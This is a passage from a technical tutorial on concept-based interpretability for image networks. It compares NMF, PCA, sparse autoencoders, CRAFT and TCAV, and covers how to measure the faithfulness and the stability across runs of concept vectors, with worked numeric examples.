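| 2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0 |

The number of concepts changes what the method finds. With one concept, the vector points towards the head. With two, the factorisation has no error, but the head no longer has its own vector and is represented as a wheel plus a leaf. With three, the head can again have its own vector, (1, 1), but the error is also zero with (2, 1) in its place, because the head equals 1.5 × (2, 1) + 1.5 × (0, 1). A run that starts from (2, 1) can therefore stop there, so the result depends on the starting values.

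Real layers have the same problem. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) note in *CRAFT* that NMF generally has no unique solution and that the alternating procedure is guaranteed to reach only a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve. A simple precaution is to run the procedure from several starting points and keep the vectors that recur.

### Why the parts add up

Since no entry is negative, one concept can't cancel another, and every activation must be a sum of parts. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorisation, requires perpendicular vectors but allows negative numbers. Without its usual step of subtracting the mean, PCA turns the example into the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The wheel is then 1.5 times the first vector plus 1.5 times the second, and the leaf is 1.5 times the first minus 1.5 times the second. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second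 vector represents "wheel" when its score is positive and "leaf" when it is negative, so it is hard to present to a person as one concept.

The rows of P describe what each concept adds to the activations, so they are more like the difference of means than like classifier weights. An activation's dot product with a row doesn't measure how much of the concept is present. In the three-concept solution, the wheel's dot product with (1, 1) is 3, although its score for that concept is 0. To analyse a new image, Zhang and colleagues therefore keep P fixed and solve for new scores.

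They recommend using the last map of a CNN that then averages each channel and applies one linear layer. If W holds that layer's weights for a class, the importance of each concept is given by P W. If the weights for "car" are (2, −1), the importances in the two-concept solution are 2 and −1. The average scores over the four positions are 1.5 and 1.5, so the class output is 1.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as the network computes from the averaged channels. In a real layer, the part of A that S P misses adds a remainder.

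To measure that loss, Zhang and colleagues fed the reconstructed activations through the rest of ResNet-50, using 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the original outputs best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. People found PCA's concepts much harder to recognize, however. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw a highlighted image region and had to pick the matching concept from five candidates:

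| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74% | 66% | 38% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 63% | 45% | 40% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% | 79% | 57% |

NMF's advantage over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The figures for all three methods are somewhat too high because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. NMF is still a reasonable default, since it was nearly as accurate as PCA and its concepts were at least as recognizable as those from k-means.

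### Breaking concepts into smaller ones

CRAFT also uses NMF, but applies it to the activations of random image crops, averaging each channel over the crop. It selects images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, so the concepts can also explain mistakes. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest scores for it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. The idea is that earlier layers still separate concepts of the same class that late layers merge.

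Fel and colleagues tested whether the smaller concepts were clearer. When people had to find the odd one out among five crops of the same class, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for laypeople and from 70% to 75% for machine learning experts. The experts' increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original concept or the smaller one, about 75% chose the smaller one.

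CRAFT measures importance by multiplying each concept's scores by random numbers between 0 and 1 and observing the output. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other concepts were held fixed. If the output is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The indices are the same for −3m₁ + m₂, so they measure how strongly a concept affects the output but not whether the concept raises or lowers the output. CRAFT can also trace a concept's score back to the pixels that caused it.

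Fel and colleagues tested the practical value of explanations by having people study a network's predictions together with explanations and then predict its output on new images. Each method's score was these people's accuracy divided by that of people who had received no explanations. For a network that distinguished huskies from wolves with the help of a bias in the data, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34 and ACE 1.15. For fossil leaves, CRAFT scored only slightly higher than the best heatmap method (1.15 against 1.13). For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than without any.

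### Rotating the feature space

A patch of an image usually shows only a few of all possible concepts, so most detectors in a good set should not respond to it. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, therefore rotate the feature space until as few detectors as possible respond to each activation pixel. Each detector is a linear model followed by a sigmoid, and its vector is perpendicular to those of all the others.

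The search uses four losses. The sparsity loss divides the detectors' outputs by their sum and computes the entropy, which is low if one detector dominates. For two detectors with outputs 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47, compared with 1 for two equal outputs. But it is also 0.47 for outputs of 0.09 and 0.01, although both detectors respond only weakly. The maximum activation loss rewards high absolute outputs, so it is 0.47 for 0.9 and 0.1 but 3.79 for 0.09 and 0.01. The third loss penalizes detectors that almost never respond, and the fourth favors a wide margin between "yes" and "no".

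The method finds directions without labels, but Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden to name them afterwards, giving each direction the label with the highest IoU. They compared the result with vectors fitted to 660 labelled concepts. The mined directions had a higher total IoU, but the fitted vectors covered more distinct concepts, since several mined directions often received the same label. The higher total is weak evidence that mining is better, because a mined direction gets whichever label suits it best, while a fitted vector has to match its assigned concept, however rare. In VGG16, even the network's original channels had a higher total than the fitted vectors.

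The assumption that concept vectors are perpendicular is also strong. Doumanoglou and colleagues support it with the average angle between their fitted vectors, which was 86° in one network and 88° in another. But random directions in these 512-channel layers would be almost perpendicular too, so the average is weak evidence. The smallest angle was 45.5°, which shows that some concepts overlap.

Two years later, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) dropped this requirement. Its method learns two vectors per concept, one for detecting it and one for adding it to an activation, in line with the distinction Pahde and colleagues draw between classifier weights and pattern-based vectors. The method also uses the rest of the network during the search, so that the network's prediction tends to be uncertain on activations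 where the concept detectors are undecided. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the method recovers the true directions in synthetic data and often scores substantially better than PCA and NMF on interpretability measures in real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few concepts. Its encoder computes the scores S from the activations with one linear layer and a cut-off, and its decoder multiplies S by a matrix of concept vectors. In a TopK SAE, the cut-off keeps only the K highest scores for each activation and sets the rest to zero. An SAE can have many more concepts than the layer has channels, and it can learn from millions of images because it trains in small batches.

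*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs and the older methods all approximate A by S P, under different restrictions. K-means allows only one concept per activation, PCA requires perpendicular vectors, NMF forbids negative numbers, and SAEs limit how many scores can be above zero. At the same level of sparsity, SAEs reconstructed activations better than variants of NMF in all four large vision models tested.

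The drawback is that a second training run can produce very different concepts. To measure this, Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same images, changing only the random seed. They paired the concept vectors of two runs one to one, chose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, and took the mean. These are the results for 2,000 concepts in DINOv2, a large vision transformer:

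| Method | Variance of the activations explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a penalty on large scores | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF (vectors may have negative entries) | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF (vectors are mixtures of activations) | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel and colleagues take a mean similarity of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts reappear in a new run and half are replaced. The mean alone can't show this, because two pairs of concepts with cosines of 1 and 0.08 have the same mean as two pairs at 0.54, and in the second case neither concept reappears unchanged.

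The last row of the table is their remedy. An ordinary SAE can place a concept vector anywhere, even where no activations lie, whereas an archetypal SAE allows only weighted averages of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the made-up layer, it could use (1.5, 1.5), the point halfway between the wheel and the leaf, but not (3, −3), because no such average of the four activations gives that point. Averaging over all the activations would take too much computation, so the method first condenses them into 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each average, which brings reconstruction quality back to the level of an ordinary SAE.

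The gain in stability is large, but some of it may come from the starting values of the concept vectors. In the published pseudocode, each vector starts at one of the cluster centres, so two runs that use the same centres start with the same vectors. Ordinary SAEs usually start from random vectors. Starting an ordinary SAE from the centres would show how much of the gain comes from the restriction itself.

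Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts matched known objects. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a concept that revealed its presence. In a ResNet-50, accuracy was 82% for the TopK SAE, 83% for semi-NMF and 96% for the archetypal SAE. If the four objects are always different, answering "absent" every time would score between 56% and 80%. This baseline makes the first two results less impressive than they seem, and the archetypal SAE's lead more impressive.

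### Do the concepts explain the output?

A stable and recognizable set of concepts may still explain the network's decisions poorly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if a simple calculation can turn it into the network's output. They argue that earlier tests made mining methods look more faithful than they are.

Many earlier tests delete the most important concepts and measure how much the output changes. Ghorbani and colleagues removed image segments, for instance, and the CRAFT team set concept scores to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting something to zero or grey may not remove the concept cleanly. It may also create activations unlike any the network normally produces, making its output hard to interpret.

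Other tests reconstruct the activation from the concept scores and pass it through the network's own final layer. This leaves out the importances, although they are part of what the user sees. SURF, Kumar and Ahuja's measure, uses only the explanation. For each class, it calculates

predicted output = sum over concepts of (importance × concept score)

and adds the network's constant for that class. Suppose that a class has the output weights (3, 4) and the activation is (1, 2), so that the network's output is 11. A perfect explanation has one concept vector, (0.6, 0.8), with an importance of 5. The concept score is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and 5 × 2.2 = 11. If somebody replaces the importance with 0.5, SURF predicts 1.1 and registers a large error. The test used for ICE reconstructs the activation as 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), applies the weights (3, 4) and still gets 11.

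SURF reports two errors. One is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual outputs over all classes. The other converts both sets of outputs to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the actual probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the predicted ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the second error is 0.2. Including all classes matters because an explanation can predict the top class correctly and still be wrong about all the others.

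To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the final layer of a ResNet-50 and then replaced parts of it with random numbers. A sound measure should show no error at first and a growing error afterwards. The table gives the error in probabilities:

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test used for ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
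| Test used for ICE | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The ConceptSHAP test trains an extra network with about a million weights to reconstruct the activations, and it gives random concepts much higher scores than perfect ones. The score seems to depend more on how well that network trains than on the explanation. SURF was certain to pass the test in the first column, because it uses the same formula as the final layer, but it could have failed the other two. Those two columns also show that agreement on the top class is a weak criterion, since SURF's formula still picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images when the importances were random.

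### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven mining methods, using a ResNet-50 that sorts images into 101 classes and five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error in outputs | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | learns vectors that preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
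| CRAFT | NMF on crops | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | NMF on activation pixels | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | several directions per concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | MCD on image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | TopK autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The random explanation in the earlier test had errors of 3.17 and 0.883. The first three methods are therefore about as bad as the random explanation on both measures, and ICE is better than it only on probabilities. Even the SAE misplaces about a fifth of the probability on average.

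Kumar and Ahuja suggest two causes. First, most of the methods find concepts from images of one class, and those concepts work poorly on the images of other classes that SURF includes. Second, ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also rely on a remainder that nobody can interpret, which SURF leaves out because users never see it.

The units of the importance scores probably affect the error too. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance and can't be negative, so multiplying them by concept scores can't be expected to give the network's outputs. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja calculated importances directly from the output weights. SURF's penalty on CRAFT is fair if users are supposed to add up the numbers they see, but a high error doesn't prove that the concepts are wrong. Recalculating every method's importances from the output weights would separate errors caused by the units from errors caused by the concepts.

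The ranking was similar on other tasks, although not every method could run on all of them. On a network that predicts attributes of faces, MCD had the lowest error in outputs (2.83), followed by the SAE (3.16). On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's prediction differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The appendix of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also covers two older CNNs, and the SAE again had the lowest errors on both. On VGG11, however, its error in probabilities was 0.567, and it matched the network's top class for only 62% of images, compared with 94% for ICE.

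### How many concepts to ask for

Researchers have usually set the number of concepts by habit, using 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT, for example. Kumar and Ahuja propose increasing it until the SURF error stops falling. This worked for MCD and HU-MCD, whose errors fell steadily and then levelled off. The SAE's errors fell at first and then fluctuated. For CDISCO, ConceptSHAP, CRAFT and ICE, adding concepts improved the errors little or made at least one of them worse.

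The result for ICE seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that the reconstruction improved as they added concepts. But they measured the error only for the class the concepts came from, and they didn't account for the importances. More concepts can preserve more of the activations without improving the displayed explanation.

SURF works only on a network's final linear layer, because the path from a middle layer to the output isn't a simple sum. For middle layers, researchers can pass reconstructed activations through the rest of the network and look for the number of concepts beyond which the output stops improving. That number is an upper limit on how many concepts to use, since people can't keep many in mind at once.

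### Naming the concepts

Mined concepts have no names, and some uses don't require them. For example, researchers can match concepts between two networks by how much the concepts' masks overlap. For most other purposes, someone has to look at the images with the highest scores and decide what they have in common. A person can recognize things that no list of labels contains. In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one concept for the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not to their customers. People can also select only the patterns they need, as Mikriukov and colleagues did for their synthetic images of body parts.

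People often disagree about what to name these concepts. When 30 people described ACE's concepts in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "person" or "human" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names would lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from behind.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have identified a concept correctly. In Zhang and colleagues' study of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts and people who saw NMF's both reported 78% confidence, but the PCA group matched 38% of concepts correctly and the NMF group 74%.

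A name can also fit the top images and still be too narrow. A ResNet-50 mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel, and researchers using CRAFT traced the mistake to two concepts, which they named "dirt" and "ski pants". The name "ski pants" comes from pictures of people clearing snow. "Padded legs" might describe the same pictures, and it would make the mistake less strange, because a spacesuit has padded legs too.

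It therefore helps to have several people name each concept independently, and to show them images with middling scores as well as the highest. They should also be free to answer that a concept has no clear meaning. Researchers can then test the name by collecting new images that fit it and new images that don't, and checking whether the concept's scores separate the two groups.

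## Measuring whether repeated fits agree

Two runs of the same method on the same network can produce different vectors for the same concept because the example images change or the fit involves chance. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this by keeping 60 concept images fixed and fitting vectors against 30 different sets of 60 random images. In ResNet-50, SVM vectors for the same concept had a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.82 for difference-of-means vectors. The two methods were almost equally accurate, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a second run will find a similar direction.

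### Retrieval stability

Mikriukov and colleagues combine agreement and accuracy in one number. For one concept in one layer, they define

separability = mean F1 score over all runs

consistency = mean cosine similarity over all pairs of runs

retrieval stability = separability × consistency

The F1 score measures how well a vector separates its concept from the other concepts in the test, not from random images. If three runs have F1 scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the cosines between their vectors are 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, then separability is 0.8, consistency is 0.9 and stability is 0.72.

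They fitted each vector 15 times, which gives 105 pairs. Each run used 100 examples per concept, 80 for fitting and 20 for testing. The networks were three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three classifiers (ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet). The concepts were three body parts for the detectors and three textures for the classifiers. The researchers compared vectors with one weight per channel (1D), per position (2D), and for every channel at every position (3D). These are the results for the first of the ten layers they sampled in YOLOv5:

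| Shape | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D | 0.977 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| 2D | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.223 |
| 3D | 0.346 | 0.576 | 0.199 |

The 1D vectors also had the highest stability in the best layer of every network:

| Network | Best 1D | Best 2D | Best 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
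| ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.876 | 0.474 | 0.752 |
| EfficientNet | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.816 |

The 3D vectors did worse mainly because they were less consistent. In ResNet-50 they separated the concepts better than 1D vectors in every layer, but their consistency was never above 0.75. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that 80 examples are too few for so many weights.

The most stable layer can differ from the one with the best separability. For 1D vectors in ResNet-50, separability peaked at 0.983 in the sixth of seven layers, where consistency was 0.882. The fifth layer was the most stable, with a consistency of 0.953 and a separability of 0.944.

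### Weaknesses of the measure

Mikriukov and colleagues don't test the stability measure itself, and it has several weaknesses. One is that stability is a product, so it doesn't show which factor is low. The 2D vectors in ResNet-50's last sampled layer had a stability of 0.976 × 0.423 = 0.413, and the 3D vectors in YOLOv5's fourth layer had 0.553 × 0.723 = 0.400. The ResNet-50 vectors are almost identical in every run but can't separate the concepts. The YOLOv5 vectors are fair detectors, but their direction changes from run to run, so more examples might help. Researchers should therefore report both factors.

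Separability also has a high baseline. With three equally common concepts, always answering "yes" scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.4. The 2D vectors scored below 0.5 in 28 of the 51 layers, so guessing could account for much of their apparent stability. With ten equally common concepts, always answering "yes" would score only 0.18, so stability scores from studies with different numbers of concepts aren't comparable.

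The cosine between two random vectors tends to be closer to zero when the vectors have more weights. In ResNet-50's last map, it is typically within about 0.14 of zero for 2D vectors (49 weights), 0.02 for 1D vectors and 0.003 for 3D vectors. This gives 2D vectors a small advantage, but it can't explain the large gap between 1D and 3D.

Shared images can matter far more. If someone picks 60 arbitrary images as the "concept" and separately subtracts the means of two different random sets from their mean, the two resulting vectors will have a cosine of about 0.5, because half of the noise in each comes from the same 60 images. The 0.82 that Schmalwasser and colleagues found for the difference of means should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.5, not 0.

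The same problem would arise if every run drew its 80 training images from the same 100. Two runs would then share 64 images on average, and the difference of means between two arbitrary groups of images would have a consistency of about 0.8. Mikriukov and colleagues say that their runs had different initialization conditions, but not how much the images overlapped between runs. Many of their 3D vectors had a consistency far below 0.8, so overlap doesn't guarantee agreement when the fit is noisy.

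The tests were also small, with only three concepts per network and 20 test images per concept, so one missed image lowers a run's recall by 5 percentage points. The best 1D scores, from 0.876 to 0.915, are too close to rank the networks, especially since the detectors and classifiers were tested on different concepts.

### Why the variance falls as 1/N

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Julia Wenkmann and Damien Garreau, examines how the result depends on the number N of random images used as negatives. The concept images are the same in every run. The paper measures disagreement by the variance of the vector, the sum of the variances of its entries over many runs. For vectors of length 1, this variance equals 1 minus the expected cosine between two runs, so it contains the same information as consistency.

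The difference of means is the simplest case. The mean of the concept images never changes, so all the variance comes from the mean of the N random images. Averaging N independent values divides their variance by N, which gives

variance of the vector = total variance of one random image's activation / N

If a random image in the made-up two-channel layer is equally likely to have the activation (3, 3), (3, 0), (0, 3) or (0, 0), each channel has a variance of 2.25, and the total is 4.5. The variance of the vector is then 0.45 with 10 random images and 0.045 with 100.

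Logistic regression has no such simple formula. Wenkmann and Garreau analyse the version with a penalty on large weights and make four assumptions:

- The random activations surround the mean of the concept images, so that in every direction some of them lie beyond it.
- The constant b in the classifier's score falls at a steady rate as the concept images become a smaller share of the data. More precisely, N × e^b approaches a fixed number.
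- The vector approaches a single limit as N grows.
- Very large activations are sufficiently rare. This is always true if the activations can't exceed some maximum.

From these assumptions, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the difference between the fitted vector and its limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance. The slope of the loss is zero at the fitted weights and changes almost linearly near the limit, so the error in the weights is roughly a fixed matrix times an average over N random images. The variance of that average falls as 1/N. The proof gives the speed at which the vector converges, but relies on the third assumption for the convergence itself. They checked the assumptions on their data and also derived the same rate for a linear SVM.

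In their experiments, they increased N from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 vectors at each step. They repeated this ten times, for several image networks as well as for networks that process text or tables. They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance, where b is now the part that doesn't shrink. The table gives their curves for textures in the second of ResNet-50's four stages, with the values that follow from them:

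| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 95% |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 86% |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 37% |

If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop by 97%. The difference of means comes close to this, but most of the SVM's variance remains. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method, which overstates how fast the SVM's variance falls in this range.

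Randomness in the fit may explain the rest. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between their SVM vectors to it, because their software fits the SVM in random steps. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the starting values made almost no difference, but they tested this with logistic regression on a small network that predicts income. Fitting the SVM several times to the same images would show how much the vectors vary from randomness alone in a given network.

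The 1/N rule also leaves out the variance due to the choice of concept images. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, give the variance of the difference of means when both sets are random:

variance = V₁ / N + V₂ / n

Here n is the number of concept images, and V₁ and V₂ are the total variances of the random and the concept activations. Suppose both equal V and there are 50 concept images. The vector's variance is then 0.040 V with 50 random images, 0.022 V with 500, and never less than 0.020 V. Adding random images can therefore at most halve it, and reducing it further requires more concept images. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images, the vectors were more stable with more of them.

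### How many examples are enough

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated their test with 20, 40 and 60 training examples per concept. Stability rose with the number of examples, but in most cases 80 were only slightly better than 40 (as in SqueezeNet) or 60 (as in YOLOv5 and SSD). They recommend at least 40 to 60 examples in the discussion of results, but a minimum of 60 in the conclusion. Since some networks needed more than 40, 60 is the safer choice.

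A rough calculation shows why the gains shrink. In a space with many dimensions, the errors of two independent runs are almost perpendicular to each other and to the average vector, so

consistency ≈ 1 / (1 + r)

where r is the variance of the vector divided by the squared length of the average vector. If the numbers of positives and negatives grow together, r falls as 1 over the number of examples. The table shows what this predicts for a vector that has a consistency of 0.95 with 80 examples, like many of the 1D vectors, and for one that has 0.60, like many of the 3D vectors:

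| Examples per concept | Consistent vector | Less consistent vector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 160 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 320 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The number of examples needed depends on the kind of vector. The first vector improves little beyond 60 examples, while the second still has much room to improve at 80. In YOLOv5's first layer, 3D vectors would need 6,400 examples per concept, about 80 times as many as 1D vectors, to be equally consistent.

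Schmalwasser and colleagues also recommend at least 60 examples per concept, but they base this on accuracy, which can level off while the direction is still changing. Even 60 can be hard to find, since a typical concept in the Broden dataset has about 50, according to Wenkmann and Garreau.

### What this means for TCAV scores

A TCAV score depends on each image's sensitivity, the rate at which the class output rises when activations move along the concept vector. The sensitivity is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, which is hard to determine when the sensitivity is near zero.

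Suppose that the estimated sensitivity of an image has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The table shows how often the estimate is positive:

| Random images | Standard deviation | True sensitivity 0.1 | True sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 69% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% | 50% |

If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random images the researcher adds. Averaging over the images of a class may not help much, because they all share one vector and their signs can flip together. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore argue that the variance of a TCAV score can stop falling even while the vector keeps improving.

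The height of the plateau varies widely. For logistic regression in the second stage of ResNet-50, the fitted curve implies that the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.07 with 10 random images to 0.04 with 300, so the plateau is low. For SVM vectors in one layer of the income network, the curve levels off at about 0.27, enough that a score of 0.7 could easily come out as a neutral 0.5. Most plateaus probably come from images whose sensitivity is small, since a sensitivity of exactly zero would be a coincidence in a real network. The signs of these small sensitivities would settle with far more data.

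### How to spend a fixed budget

Wenkmann and Garreau advise researchers who need a stable vector, for example to correct a bias in a network, to use the difference of means and put all their random images into one fit. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of an average of s independent scores is 1/s of the variance of one. In a test with 2,000 random images, the variance of the average fell as they divided the images among more runs.

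Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Splitting the random images among more runs gives each run fewer images and a noisier vector, which pushes the average score towards 0.5. In the example above, a researcher could use 400 random images for one fit or for 16 fits with 25 images each. For the image with a true sensitivity of 0.1, the correct score is 1 (positive). The single fit gives a score of 0.98 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The 16 fits give 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Splitting makes the score slightly more repeatable but raises its mean squared error from 0.02 to 0.11.

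If the true sensitivity is zero, splitting is clearly better, because the single fit gives 0 or 1 at random, while the average of 16 fits is usually close to 0.5. Splitting is therefore good for identifying neutral concepts, but it underestimates weak effects. That may be acceptable for ranking concepts by score, but not for finding out whether a weak effect exists.

α-TCAV, the method that Schnoor and colleagues propose, avoids the choice by replacing the yes-or-no count with a probability. It puts all the images into one vector, estimates the standard deviation of each sensitivity, and computes

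Φ(estimated sensitivity / standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If every true sensitivity was equally plausible beforehand, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a standard deviation of 0.05, an estimate of 0.05 counts as 0.84 and an estimate of 0.01 as 0.58. In ordinary TCAV, both count as 1. A flatter version of the formula has the same expected score as an average over several runs and, for neutral images, about a third less variance.

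They tested both versions on bird photographs with a ResNet-18, ten attributes and ten species, and drew new images for the vectors 250 times in each setting. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with the flatter version. For every method, including ordinary TCAV, the variance fell as the number of images N grew, though usually more slowly than 1/N. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so the new method matters less for ranking them than for judging how certain a borderline result is.

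### Stable but wrong

More images bring a vector closer to its limit, but the limit itself can be wrong. In the earlier example, most striped images showed animals. Adding images of the same kind would make repeated fits agree more closely on (2, 1) instead of the true direction, (1, 0).

In the bird experiment, an attribute such as a wing colour is common in some species and rare in others, so a vector fitted to all the images together partly represents species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore computed a second direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. As the number of images grew, the scores became less variable, but for some of the smoothed methods their error relative to this second direction rose slightly, because there was less random noise to mask the systematic error.

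Nicolson and colleagues describe other faults that can recur in every run. A vector can mix its concept with related ones, or depend on where in the image the concept appears. The vector also depends on the choice of negatives, and *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that exploits this. Comparing runs that all draw their negatives from one collection would not reveal this dependence.

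### How to report stability

A useful stability test needs only a few steps beyond fitting the vectors:

1. Draw new concept images and new negatives for each of at least 15 runs. If there are too few concept images for that, report how many images two runs share on average.
2. Report separability and consistency separately for each concept, together with the number of images, the number of weights and the F1 score for always answering "yes".
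3. Repeat the procedure with arbitrary images in place of the concept images. This gives the level of consistency to expect without any real concept.
4. Fit several vectors to exactly the same images. Any disagreement between them comes from the fitting method, and more images may not remove it.
5. Repeat the test with half as many images. If consistency drops sharply, the full set is probably still too small.
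6. If the vectors feed into a TCAV score, report the spread of that score as well, and say whether it comes from one large fit or an average over smaller ones.
7. Draw the negatives from a second collection and compare the new vectors with the old ones.

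## Measuring how much a prediction depends on a concept

A stable and accurate concept vector shows that a layer contains the concept, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. To test for this dependence, Schnoor and colleagues examine how the output changes after a step along the vector. In the made-up layer with two channels, a step along the head's vector, (1, 1), does not change the output if the later layers use only the difference between the channels.

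### Concept attribution and the TCAV score

Let f(a) be the network's output for one class when the chosen layer has the activation a. This is usually the logit, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The gradient g lists how steeply f rises with each value in a. For a small step of size ε along the concept vector v, the effects of the separate values add up:

f(a + εv) ≈ f(a) + ε (g · v)

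Subtracting f(a), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives

concept attribution = g · v

Kim and colleagues rescale v to length 1, so the attribution is the change in output per unit of distance. For a 1D vector, Mikriukov and colleagues also average the gradient over positions, so that g and v have the same number of entries.

As an example, take a layer with two values and the output

f(a) = a₁ + a₂ − 3 max(0, a₂ − 2)

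The output rises with a₂ until a₂ reaches 2 and then falls, so the gradient is (1, 1) when a₂ is below 2 and (1, −2) when it is above 2. The table gives the attributions of two concepts, "striped" with vector (0.6, 0.8) and "grassy" with vector (−0.6, 0.8), for four images of the class.

| Image | Activation | Gradient | Attribution of "striped" | Attribution of "grassy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
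| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| C | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| D | (1, 3) | (1, −2) | −1.0 | −2.2 |

The TCAV score summarizes a whole class:

TCAV score = images of the class with a positive attribution / all images of the class

Both concepts score 3 / 4 = 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept raises the output for most images, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A score of 0 can mean either that the concept always lowers the output or, as with the head above, that it has no effect, because an attribution of zero doesn't count as positive.

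### Telling an effect from chance

A vector fitted to arbitrary images also produces a score, and that score can be high. Kim and colleagues therefore fit each vector many times, typically 500, against a new set of random images each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless vector:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √runs)

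With 10 runs, an average score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 3.2. A result at least this extreme would occur by chance about 1% of the time, which is below the threshold of 2.5%. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test correctly rejected a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

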